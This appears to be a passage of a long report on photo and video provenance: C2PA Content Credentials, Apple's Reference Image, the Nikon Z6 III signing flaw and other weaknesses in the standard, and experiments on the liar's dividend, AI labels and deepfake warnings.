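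All three organisations tested AI-made files, so their results do not show how a platform would treat the newspaper's signed photograph, though there is little reason to expect better treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loss of records in screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads as a structural limit of the system, and recompression invalidates a camera's hash just as it does an AI tool's. A newspaper that wants readers to check its picture should offer the signed original on its own website.

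### Which cameras, phones and companies take part

C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That number is a poor measure of how many photographers can sign a picture. By May, 54 products had passed the conformance programme, a narrower count that includes tools for checking records as well as products that write them.

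In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. By August 2025, some Leica models supported the system without further arrangements, but Nikon and Sony offered their versions only to news agencies, according to *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025). Sony had also announced a video camera for news organisations, the PXW-Z300. Google added the system to its Pixel 10 phones in August 2025, which made signing available to people outside newsrooms. The photographer in the example would probably have had access through an employer, while a bystander filming the same arrest would have needed one of the few phones that supported the system.

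Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sit on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok joined them in July 2026, according to C2PA. Twitter was a C2PA member until Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. Although Meta is a member, Indicator found in its second audit that the company did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site.

Apple chose a different design for Apple Reference Image, an optional mode for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max that it introduced in September 2026. Apple (2026) criticises systems based on C2PA for attaching their records after capture. It argues that compromised software on a phone could replace the picture before it is signed, and that viewers could not see a failure at any later point in the editing chain. Apple also objects that such records can tie a picture to a device or person, which may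 endanger photographers.

With Apple's Reference Image feature, the camera sensor signs the raw data before they reach the phone's operating system. The camera first restarts in a mode that prevents its internal software from changing the pixels. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, compares the result to a photographic negative. If the photographer chooses to "develop" it, the phone sends the data to Apple's servers, which check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make a viewable picture, and add Apple's signature. The user can edit the ordinary version of the photograph without changing the Reference Image. All Reference Images carry the same Apple signature, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone.

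The phone also limits the possible time of capture more strictly. It collects a signed timestamp from Apple every 15 minutes on average and puts the latest one into the data that the sensor signs, so the photograph must be newer than that timestamp. A second timestamp, obtained after capture, sets the latest possible time. An ordinary C2PA timestamp sets only the latest possible time.

Apple is promoting its own product, but its criticism of the editing chain is fair because the newspaper's reader had to rely on the editing program for the link to the camera's picture. Gregory, who helped assess possible harms for C2PA and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, calls Reference Image "a serious piece of engineering". He also notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen, which the sensor would record accurately even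 if the picture on the screen were false.

In the arrest case, a Reference Image would be excellent evidence that the woman was calm when the photographer took the picture, and the newspaper could publish it beside the press office's version. A complete set of Content Credentials could show who added the tears and with what tool, which the Reference Image would not. Users can switch between the edited photograph and the Reference Image on Apple's devices, and Apple has promised that other companies' viewers will be able to show both.

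## How a provenance record can fail or mislead

Apple worries that software could replace a picture before a phone signs it. Nikon had to deal with a similar fault in 2025, when a photographer showed that one of its new cameras would sign pictures it had not taken, giving them a false record. An accurate record can also mislead. A checker may reduce a detailed history to a label that suggests the wrong thing, or a camera may sign a genuine photo of a staged or partial scene. Officials could exploit all three problems, and better security helps only against false records.

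### The Nikon camera

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Photographer Adam Horshack had two of these cameras and enabled the feature on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!". The camera with the feature enabled then combined this picture with a blank frame it had taken, using multiple exposure mode, and signed the result as its own photograph. The Content Authenticity Initiative's public checker accepted it, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*.

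Horshack exploited a gap in the camera's software without breaking the cryptography. The camera's key signed exactly the data that the software supplied, but the software had not checked where one of the layers came from. Within weeks he had also made the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains that this was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

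Some phones have stronger protection against tampering. Google says that before it issues a certificate to a Pixel 10, it can verify that the phone is genuine, that it started up securely and how recently it received security updates. But Horshack's Nikon would probably have passed similar checks, because it was a genuine camera running Nikon's own software and the fault was in a feature that Nikon had shipped.

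A fault like this could have made the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest look like the original. Suppose the White House had used such a camera to sign the weeping picture, while the calm version posted by Kristi Noem had no signature. Hany Farid's overlay would still have shown that somebody had edited one of the two, but anyone who relied on a checker to identify the original would have chosen the wrong one. The best evidence for Noem's version would have been that she posted it first.

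### Revoked certificates that checkers still accepted

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Nikon Rumors published Nikon's notice the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Later that month, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate loaded onto a camera since the launch, and that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance".

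This decision also affected honest photographers. A timestamp normally protects pictures signed before a revocation, but this fault had existed since the first day, so no cutoff date could separate sound signatures from false ones. If someone had photographed police violence with a Z6 III that week, the signature would have been worthless as evidence that the picture was genuine, and a police spokesman could have cast doubt on it by quoting Nikon accurately.

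The suspension prevented users from installing new certificates, but a camera deleted its existing certificate only when it next connected to Nikon's online service. A camera that stayed offline could keep signing images. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that an unconnected camera continues to display a revoked certificate as valid, so its owner might not know it had been revoked.

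Verification tools should have rejected the false pictures, but by default the available ones did not check for revoked certificates. When Horshack forced that check to run, the tools rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source verification program, to make the check standard, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also concluded that the company could not fix the problem alone.

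*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that in 2026 Adobe's Inspect tool still accepted Horshack's signed AI image, while another checker, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither tool showed users the revocation. The paper dates the revocation to November 2025, perhaps because Nikon announced it in September before carrying it out. If an official had published such an image, the official could have cited Adobe's result and critics could have cited Verifieddit's, leaving most people with no way to choose between them.

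Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon promised to announce on its Imaging Cloud site when the service would resume. Nikon does not appear to have made that announcement by early December 2026.

### Weaknesses in the standard

Nikon's fault was in one product, but the failure to look up revoked certificates came from a choice in the C2PA standard. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Enis Golaszewski and ten colleagues examined version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, a selection of checkers, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. Most of the team works at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member works at the NSA. Another, Neal Krawetz, develops image forensics software and has evaluated C2PA since 2021, according to the university.

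The team did the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers build a mathematical model of the exchange between a camera, a time-stamping service and a checker. Software then searches the model for sequences of events that the rules permit but the designers did not intend. These models usually assume that an attacker can intercept and replace messages but cannot break the cryptography. The team also altered signed files and ran them through real checkers.

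The analysis found that an attacker can replace a picture's timestamp without invalidating the camera's signature. The signature protects the picture, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. When the researchers replaced a timestamp, the Content Authenticity Initiative's checker displayed the altered date without warning that it might not be the original.

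An honest time-stamping service issues only the current time, so the easiest way to mislead by replacing a timestamp is to make an old picture look recent. During the French riots of October 2026, people passed off footage from Albania as French. With a replaced timestamp, old signed footage could have appeared to date from the weekend of the riots. The same method could discredit a genuine picture by dating it after the event. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest putting a signed timestamp among the camera's statements, where removing it would invalidate the provenance record.

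Location data can also be vulnerable because the standard lets manufacturers leave some parts of a file out of the hash. This is meant to let photographers, for example, later delete the place where a picture was taken. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the GPS location in this unprotected part. The researchers changed the location in a signed picture, and a checker called ProofMode Verify displayed the false one without detecting the change. An official could make a picture of a real crowd or fire appear to come from another city without altering a pixel. The researchers propose allowing deletions through additional signatures. Checkers could also reduce the danger by clearly separating signed information from the rest.

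C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it permits is to look up a particular certificate online, which can reveal whose pictures someone is checking. That is a reasonable concern for people who examine photographs from dissidents. But Golaszewski and colleagues point out that downloading a list of all revoked certificates would reveal much less, and the standard forbids checkers to use such lists. Their criticism is hard to answer, because if a system cannot reliably withdraw trust from a faulty camera, the camera's owner can keep using it to make false records.

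The paper concludes that C2PA meets neither of its two stated security goals, which are to detect tampering with the record and with the protected part of the file. It also finds that C2PA fails three goals the researchers consider essential: cameras and checkers should agree on the time, checkers should agree with one another, and the signature should protect the whole file. The conclusion about the stated goals depends on an attacker having a compromised key whose certificate a checker still accepts, so the analysis does not show that anyone can forge a record for any picture. Without such a key, changing a protected pixel still breaks the record.

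Checkers can disagree even without an attacker. The researchers found that tools could give opposite results for the same file, including on whether AI had generated it. They blame permissive rules, missing information such as version numbers, and a conformance programme that relied largely on companies' own reports without examining how products worked. Young and colleagues, in their study for Microsoft, instead describe the programme as "a transparent, industry-wide assurance process". The critics examined the programme's opening version, from June 2025, so it may have become stricter. But Adobe's tool and Verifieddit both counted as conforming products when they disagreed about the Nikon picture. Software bugs can add to the confusion. TridentStack's *CVE & CISA-KEV Catalog* lists a 2026 flaw in how the open-source Content Credentials tools checked certificates. Newer versions fix it,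 but only for sites that have installed them.

Records can also stop working with age. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed in two checkers a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. The Justice Department published the Epstein jail video almost six years after it was recorded. A signature from 2019 would still have worked only if it had a trusted timestamp that checkers took into account. Otherwise a faithful copy would have failed verification, giving people who already suspected a cover-up another reason for suspicion.

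Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, although the summary paper does not identify which. The researchers still criticise the phone for leaving locations unprotected, and they say version 2.4 of the specification, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a reply.

### Sixty possible results and twenty reliable ones

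Young and colleagues asked how much a checker could establish about a picture that had every protection from the start. They assumed that a company such as Microsoft had generated and signed the picture in a secure data centre, added an invisible watermark, and computed a fingerprint. They also assumed that the company kept the signed manifest in a database, where a checker could find it using either the watermark or the fingerprint. They then considered what a checker might find after attacks, ordinary edits or technical errors.

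The manifest in the file can give three results: it is present with a hash that matches the picture, present with a hash that does not match, or missing. The watermark and the fingerprint can each give five: it is not detected, it is detected but the database cannot be reached, or it is detected and the stored record matches, does not match or is missing. Of the 75 possible combinations, the study lists 60, apparently because the others are contradictory. For instance, a watermark could hardly lead to an exact match if the fingerprint matched nothing.

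| Signed manifest in the file | Combinations | High confidence | Reason for high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, and its hash matches the picture | 16 | 16 | The signed record is enough by itself |
| Present, but its hash does not match | 22 | 2 | The watermark leads to a stored record that matches |
| Missing | 22 | 2 | The watermark leads to a stored record that matches |

Of the 60 combinations, the 20 that give high-confidence results all depend on an exact hash match. A fingerprint alone never qualifies, because two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint. A watermark alone doesn't qualify either, so a picture that a platform has recompressed falls among the other 40 even if its watermark survives. The figures count combinations, so they don't show what share of pictures online would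 pass. According to the study, most files will probably have no usable record until more people adopt C2PA.

"High confidence" also means only that the file matches its record; the signer's statements may still be inaccurate. Horshack's picture of the pug matched its manifest perfectly, so a checker that ignored the revocation could have given it one of the highest ratings. Microsoft could vouch for the accuracy of a signer's statements only if it controlled the computers that made and signed the picture. An ordinary offline camera cannot offer this assurance, according to the study, which recommends signing pictures in secure hardware inside the device. Phones are easier to protect than personal computers because a computer's owner can change almost any program on it.

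### A real photograph labelled as AI

A reversal attack makes a checking system present real media as AI-made, or AI-made media as real. The first kind can work even when the record is accurate. In Young and colleagues' example, someone puts a real photograph into an AI tool and makes one trivial edit. The tool then signs the result and accurately records that AI modified part of it.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a signed photograph of a police officer striking a protester. A supporter of the police uses an AI tool to remove a piece of litter from the pavement and posts the copy. A checker that reads only the tool's watermark may label the copy as AI-generated or modified. Although everything the tool recorded is correct, the police chief can cite the checker's result to suggest that the blow never happened. Khanna's critics reached a similar conclusion from the watermark in his Thanksgiving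 photograph, though he says he used AI only for privacy.

The study's remedy is to show more of the record. The checker would display a small copy of the original beside the edited picture and mark the area the tool had changed. A viewer could then see that the litter had disappeared and that the blow was in both versions. The police chief could still say that someone had used AI on the picture, but that would no longer cast doubt on the blow.

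This works only if the AI tool records its input and accurately marks the edited area, and if that information reaches the viewer. Some generative tools redraw the whole frame when a user asks for one change, as may have happened to Trump's picture with Xi Jinping. If such a tool marked only the part the user had selected, it would leave the other changes unrecorded. The small copy of the original shows what the user put into the tool but does not prove that the input was a genuine photograph. The newspaper's signed manifest could supply that evidence if the tool had kept it. The newspaper's best reply would be to publish its signed original and point out that the disputed copy came later.

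Social media platforms rarely show this much. Young and colleagues illustrated how platforms differ with a picture made in Microsoft Designer. LinkedIn displayed the picture's Content Credentials automatically. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, an AI label appeared after the poster disclosed the use of AI. An official who wants people to believe a doctored picture is unlikely to disclose that. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms let users download the complete manifest, so a journalist can examine the edits even if the feed shows only a label.

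On the Pixel 10, Google (2025) separates media with verifiable proof of how they were made from media without it, to avoid having to label them "AI" or "not AI". Under this system, removing the litter from the newspaper's photograph would not make it an "AI image". But the World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a picture. An official could also use that absence to cast doubt on a picture.

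Another form of the attack leaves the real photograph untouched. Someone makes a close imitation with an AI system, runs it through a detector that correctly identifies it as synthetic, and uses that result to dispute the original. Supporters of the Iranian government did something similar when they cited an AI image of a morgue to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same place. Young and colleagues suggest that photographers could eventually deposit their manifests in a shared system, where investigators could find the original record and its date. That would help people who had signed their pictures and could safely leave a record of doing so.

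The reverse deception, passing off an AI picture as a photograph, usually does require a false record. In the study's example, an attacker removes the AI tool's record and watermark, then adds a statement that a camera took the picture and signs it with a stolen certificate. A checker can stop this only if someone has noticed the theft and the trust list reflects it. The Nikon fault allowed the same deception without a theft. The study also describes an attacker who changes the date in unsigned metadata to make a current event look like a past one. A careful checker would ignore that date. Similarly, ProofMode Verify should not have shown the Pixel's unprotected location without a warning.

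### Which results the public should see

Young and colleagues advise companies to consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Forensic investigators could still see weaker signals, such as a watermark whose stored record does not match the file. If a public tool shows weaker results, it should clearly distinguish them from the high-confidence ones.

The contradictory answers The Intercept received about the weeping picture support this advice. Both were based only on a watermark reading, so a tool that followed the study's rule would not have given the public either answer.

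Yet in a case like this, the rule could also keep the most useful evidence from viewers. If a newspaper's watermark led a checker from the weeping copy back to the calm original, the result would count as low confidence under the study's rule because the hashes differ, and a public tool might hide it. The mismatch is what viewers need to know about, so a better display would show the earlier picture with a plain warning that the posted copy differs from it. The study's exception for clearly distinguished results would allow this.

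Giving investigators separate access is a reasonable compromise if they include reporters who investigate governments. The study mentions that journalists and civil society groups could use weaker signals as part of a wider inquiry. But companies would have to decide whom to admit, and a government could press them to exclude its critics. The study also recommends limiting open access to watermark detectors, since an attacker who can test pictures repeatedly may learn to imitate or remove the mark.

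The researchers expect the policy to need revision as signed media become common. People may then begin distrusting anything without a record, and checkers may have to explain that they cannot determine where a picture came from. Citizens' recordings of human rights abuses are the study's example of media that would need other evidence. For such recordings, an empty result is safer than a misleading one only if viewers understand that it does not imply the recording is fake.

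### When the opponent is a state

Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers, such as those working for governments, to be able to undermine signed records, watermarks and fingerprints even when companies use the best available versions. They did not test this, but it is a serious concession because their company helped to found C2PA. This weakness matters more for official images than for most others, because the suspected forger may command an intelligence service.

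A government that wants a false picture to look genuine needs it signed with a key that checkers trust. It might steal a key, exploit a faulty camera or order a company under its jurisdiction to sign the picture, though the study does not discuss this last possibility. A defence ministry may not need to do any of these, since it can own and control cameras that already hold trusted keys. Discrediting a genuine picture is easier, because the government can circulate copies without their provenance records or make trivial AI edits so that the picture gets an AI label.

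Even a state has no publicly known way to alter a picture and keep the same SHA-256 hash. If several independent organisations receive a witness's file, or its hash, on the day of an event, officials cannot later replace the picture with an altered version without being caught. This check does not require anyone to trust a camera maker or a certificate authority. It does not prove that the picture is truthful, or who took it.

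Detectors can still be used when every record has been lost or corrupted, and Young and colleagues recommend them as an additional line of defence. They also describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so its remaining mistakes do more damage. The same is probably true of signatures. If the public learned to accept every signed photograph, a state that could forge even a few records would gain more from them than it could from an unsigned fake today.

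### Accurate records of misleading scenes

Perfect security would not stop an official from signing a misleading picture. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites guidance in which national cybersecurity agencies recognise that legitimate signers can sign misleading statements.

Whether a provenance record helps depends on what the official claims. Vladimir Putin told Oliver Stone that footage of US forces in Afghanistan showed Russian forces in Syria. Reliable information about the camera, place and date would have exposed that error, because the claim was about where the footage came from. Trump's first clip of a boat strike would have been harder to challenge in this way. A signature from the aircraft's camera could have confirmed that every frame was authentic, which would have made Trump's account of a single missile seem more credible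 without providing evidence for it.

An agency can also sign a genuine recording from a badly placed camera, such as the one that missed the staircase in the jail where Jeffrey Epstein died, and use it to suggest a conclusion that the footage does not support.

Some manufacturers are trying to detect one kind of misleading scene. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution, which supported only still pictures as of December 2026, can verify that a camera photographed a three-dimensional subject rather than a flat image on a screen. This could expose a forger who uses a trusted camera to photograph an AI picture on a screen, but not a scene staged with actors in uniform or with real prisoners whom guards had ordered to smile.

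Choosing what to film may be safer for an official who controls the camera than forging a record, because it leaves no alteration to find. When an agency publishes a signed clip, reporters should ask when the camera started and stopped recording, what was outside the frame, and who else was filming.

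## Experiments on what people believe after a denial, a label or a credential

Researchers have tested Chesney and Citron's prediction of a liar's dividend in online experiments, and others have tested whether AI labels, deepfake warnings and Content Credentials help viewers judge what they see. In most of these experiments, people saw a short clip or a mocked-up post and gave their opinions right afterwards. In a real scandal, people hear competing accounts for weeks, so the results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to the size it would have there.

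### False denials of text and video

The largest test is by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, who ran five studies of 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022 and published them in the *American Political Science Review*. Each participant learned of a real scandal over an insensitive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In two of the studies, some participants watched the remark on video while others read a transcript.

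Participants then saw either no reply from the politician or an invented statement in which he falsely called the story misinformation. In the statement, he either appealed to general uncertainty about what is true or blamed his opponents, which invited supporters to rally behind him. The researchers measured support by asking whether participants would back, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

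The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Political psychologists commonly call an effect of 0.1 small and 0.2 medium.

| The politician's claim | Text, February 2021 | Text, November 2022 | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
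| My opponents are behind this | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

Among people who read the transcript in the first study, about 44 per cent said they would not support a politician who stayed silent. The figure was 32 to 34 per cent when the politician made either false claim. That is a large effect for one short statement, although participants read it immediately after the scandal and heard nothing from anyone else.

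The politicians gained much less when there was a video. Three of the four tests found no clear benefit, and the researchers could not determine why the fourth differed. It took place just after the 2022 elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger. The share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22 per cent in the first study to 8 per cent in the later one. If familiarity is the reason, the benefit has probably grown since. The wording of the denials may also explain part of the gap between text and video, because calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of making one, while disputing a written story requires only a denial.

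The researchers expected attacks on opponents to work mainly among supporters of the politician's own party. When they combined the text results, they found a gain of 0.28 standard deviations in that group, but also a gain of 0.17 among supporters of the other party.

It is less clear that the claims worked by making people doubt the scandal. Early studies found no significant change in belief, perhaps because the question was ambiguous. In the fifth study, 2,838 people judged whether the politician "really said" the words. About 44 per cent thought so when the politician was silent, and 35 or 36 per cent after a false claim. Some participants may have believed the report but still thought better of the politician for fighting back. A provenance record could not change their minds, because they already accepted the evidence.

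Another of the studies, a text-only experiment with 2,996 people, compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mentioning misinformation may therefore add little to the usual benefit of a denial. The researchers note that plain denials may also have become more effective now that people expect misinformation, which their experiment could not test.

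Fact-checking seemed to help in the second study. When participants read a statement rejecting the politician's false claim, the gain in support fell from 0.08 standard deviations to almost nothing. However, the 0.08 gain was only borderline significant, which weakens this evidence.

### A larger effect in Germany

Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger benefit with video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in a German online sample, most of them students, a genuine clip of an American politician slurring a speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House of Representatives, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the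 politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, Phelan scored 4.39 after the deepfake claim and 2.97 after the apology. Comey scored 4.07 and 3.01. The average gap was about one standard deviation. The politician's choice of response accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in ratings that the experiment's other factors did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.22).

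Participants who read the false claim were also more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video. On a scale where 4 meant undecided, the average rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan's clip and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey's. Even after Comey called a genuine video fake, the average viewer was undecided about it.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno compared denials of video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared the deepfake claim only with an apology. We therefore cannot tell from the Grohmann result whether the claim improved a politician's standing or the apology damaged it. But the different comparisons cannot fully explain the gap between the two teams' results, because Schiff, Schiff and Bueno also compared a false claim with an apology, for a written scandal, and found an advantage only a tenth as large as Grohmann and colleagues did.

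The kind of scandal may explain much of the remaining difference. Slurred speech can have an innocent cause, such as illness or tiredness, and an apology makes that harder to believe. An apology for an offensive remark adds less, because people can already read the remark. The studies also measured different outcomes. An apparent admission of being drunk at work bears directly on leadership ability, while the American measure included voting and giving money, which people may be slower to change.

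Grohmann and colleagues emphasise familiarity. About half of the American clips were somewhat familiar to their viewers, and people tend to find information more credible when they have encountered it before. The German participants mostly did not know the politicians and could not vote for them, so they had little reason to defend or attack either one. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people react to politicians they have no stake in, but a poor guide to how Phelan's own voters would react.

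The German study also suggests that only a small part of the benefit came from viewers suspecting that the video was manipulated. In a statistical model, this suspicion accounted for 0.20 points of the 1.22-point advantage over an apology. The exact split is uncertain because the analysis was exploratory and relied on a single question about manipulation. If the estimate is roughly right, proving that the clip was genuine would have removed only about a sixth of the advantage.

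### Provenance records in a news feed

An early experiment on provenance records also found that viewers misread them. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a feed resembling Twitter. Participants rated their trust in each picture or video and the accuracy of its claim. They then saw the same feed with provenance information added and rated everything again.

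The records usually lowered trust in deceptive posts, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one. But they also made some participants' judgments of honest posts less accurate. The team also tested records marked incomplete or invalid. Both marks reduced trust in the media itself, and the invalid mark reduced it more. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, an incomplete record could mean only that an editor had used a program that did not support the standard, while an invalid one meant deliberate tampering.

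Ordinary resizing can also make a record invalid, so people who react to a real failed check as the participants did will distrust some genuine photographs. Feng and colleagues concluded that viewers confuse the credibility of a record with the credibility of the picture. Changing the icon or the terminology made no significant difference. Three members of the team worked for Adobe or the BBC, which both helped to develop Content Credentials, so they had no obvious interest in finding this problem. One weakness is that participants rated the same posts twice and may have taken the new information as a hint to change their ratings.

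*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, by Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, describes a larger and more recent experiment with results more favorable to the system. In autumn 2024, 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway each looked at six previews of news articles, three from a highly trusted outlet in their country and three from a less trusted one (in Britain, BBC News and The Sun). The pictures had no credential, a small logo, a panel with the source and date, or a full panel that also described checks and edits. Participants who saw provenance information found the pictures more transparent and credible, and they trusted the outlet more.

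However, the researchers deliberately left out AI-generated pictures and chose mostly neutral stories about finance and economics. They also wrote some of the provenance details themselves where the real ones were unavailable. The experiment therefore showed that a credential makes ordinary news pictures more credible, but not whether it helps people tell honest pictures from deceptive ones. A credential might also increase trust in a misleadingly cropped picture from a defence ministry.

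The two experiments are compatible. Trattner and colleagues tested intact records on ordinary news, while the earlier team included deceptive posts and broken records. In both, viewers seem to have used the state of a picture's record as a sign of whether to believe it, which is safe only when accurate pictures have intact records and deceptive ones do not.

More detailed disclosure may reduce the confusion. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experimental feed in which people who post pictures can mark the areas AI changed, explain why and attach the source image. Viewers can blur the marked areas. Fifteen viewers used it to examine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and reported becoming more aware that AI can alter just part of a picture. Approving of the disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. People taking part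 in a study about disclosure probably pay closer attention than most social media users do.

### Labels and the pictures without them

Labelling some AI pictures may change how people see unlabelled ones. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested this on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each participant saw twelve mocked-up Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six showed real news photographs and six showed pictures that AI had generated or altered. For two of the three groups, the researchers labelled a random half of the AI pictures, either as "AI-generated" or as "Misleading". The third group saw no labels.

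The labels reduced people's belief in the events shown in the labelled pictures by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also made unlabelled pictures seem more authentic, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. This slightly benefits genuine photographs, but it also benefits AI pictures that have no label.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Everyone judged the claims in the same 24 posts, which paired AI-made or human-made pictures with true or false captions in equal numbers to separate a picture's origin from the truth of its caption. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI picture, and for the last group a third of the pictures were mislabelled.

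The labels helped slightly with their intended task. People correctly rejected false claims illustrated with AI pictures 84.9 per cent of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1 per cent when they were not. But people who saw labels were also more likely than the group that saw none to believe false claims illustrated with human-made photographs, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures. They seem to have treated the label as a judgment on whether the caption was true.

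Overall, people in the labelled groups were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. That result was of borderline statistical significance and depends on the mix of posts. A quarter of the posts paired a true claim with a realistic AI picture, which is rare in real news. The researchers could not find enough examples, so they wrote true captions for pictures that had originally accompanied false ones. The effect on human-made photographs is more relevant to disputes with officials, who can mislead without AI. For example, AI labels on other posts could have made the footage from Albania that was presented as French riots more convincing.

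Participants also reported labelling errors that did not exist. Among those whose labels were all correct, 67.3 per cent said they had noticed unlabelled AI pictures, and 48.9 per cent thought some human-made pictures had been wrongly labelled. The questions may have prompted these answers, but they still suggest that many people would find it plausible if an official dismissed an accurate label as a mistake. About three-quarters of those who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

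### Fakes that keep their influence after a warning

A fake can still influence people who have been correctly warned about it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants watched someone appear to confess. The first two, with 175 and 275 people in the United States, showed a fictional local official seeming to admit to taking a bribe. Some participants saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake with the same script. A control group saw a version in which background noise hid the incriminating words.

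Before watching the video, some people in the second experiment read a general warning that deepfakes exist. Others read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, and they got this warning even if the video was real. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The control group averaged −0.29.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
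|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence, but people who received it still rated the official guiltier than the control group did. In the first experiment, so did the 52 people who received the warning and agreed that the video was fake. More than half of those 52 cited what he said in the video as a reason to think him guilty.

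The official was fictional, so some participants may have been playing along with the story when they judged his guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this could explain part of the result. A person who believed the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong weeping and then learned that it had been altered would be correcting a belief about a real woman. It is uncertain whether the picture would influence that person more or less than the fictional confession influenced the participants.

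Chesney and Citron argue that educating people about fakes helps liars. The general warning did not make participants significantly more likely to call the real recording a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of the official's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49. A guilty official could therefore benefit from a public information campaign that never mentioned him. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings at all.

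The specific warning on the real recording is the closest of these tests to a false denial. Guilt ratings were lower with the warning than without one, and 66 per cent of participants thought the official guilty because of the video, compared with 90 per cent without a warning. The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, did not clearly repeat this result. Its video showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The average rating was 1.56 with a false warning on the real video and 2.00 without one, a difference that could be due to chance, and the warning hardly changed whether people thought the video was fake. Neither warning came from the accused person, who would have had an obvious motive for giving it.

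Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, tested whether discrediting the person in a fake makes a warning more effective. They ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions.

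Warned viewers were still more likely to think the politician guilty than people who had seen no video. Introducing the witness as someone with fraud convictions also reduced the accusation's influence, but it did not make the warning more effective. The warning made a bigger difference when the witness was introduced as a doctor. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the video's effect. It was reasonable for viewers to remain somewhat suspicious of the politician, because they had been told only that the content was "likely to be false". Still, when an official uses a fabricated recording to accuse someone, a prompt correction may leave much of the damage in place.

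In the first experiment, Spearing and colleagues tried to lower the witness's credibility more subtly, by giving her an Indian accent instead of a British one. But British participants found the Indian-accented version more convincing. The researchers suggest that people may notice flaws in synthetic speech more easily when the accent is familiar.

### What a missing credential should tell a viewer

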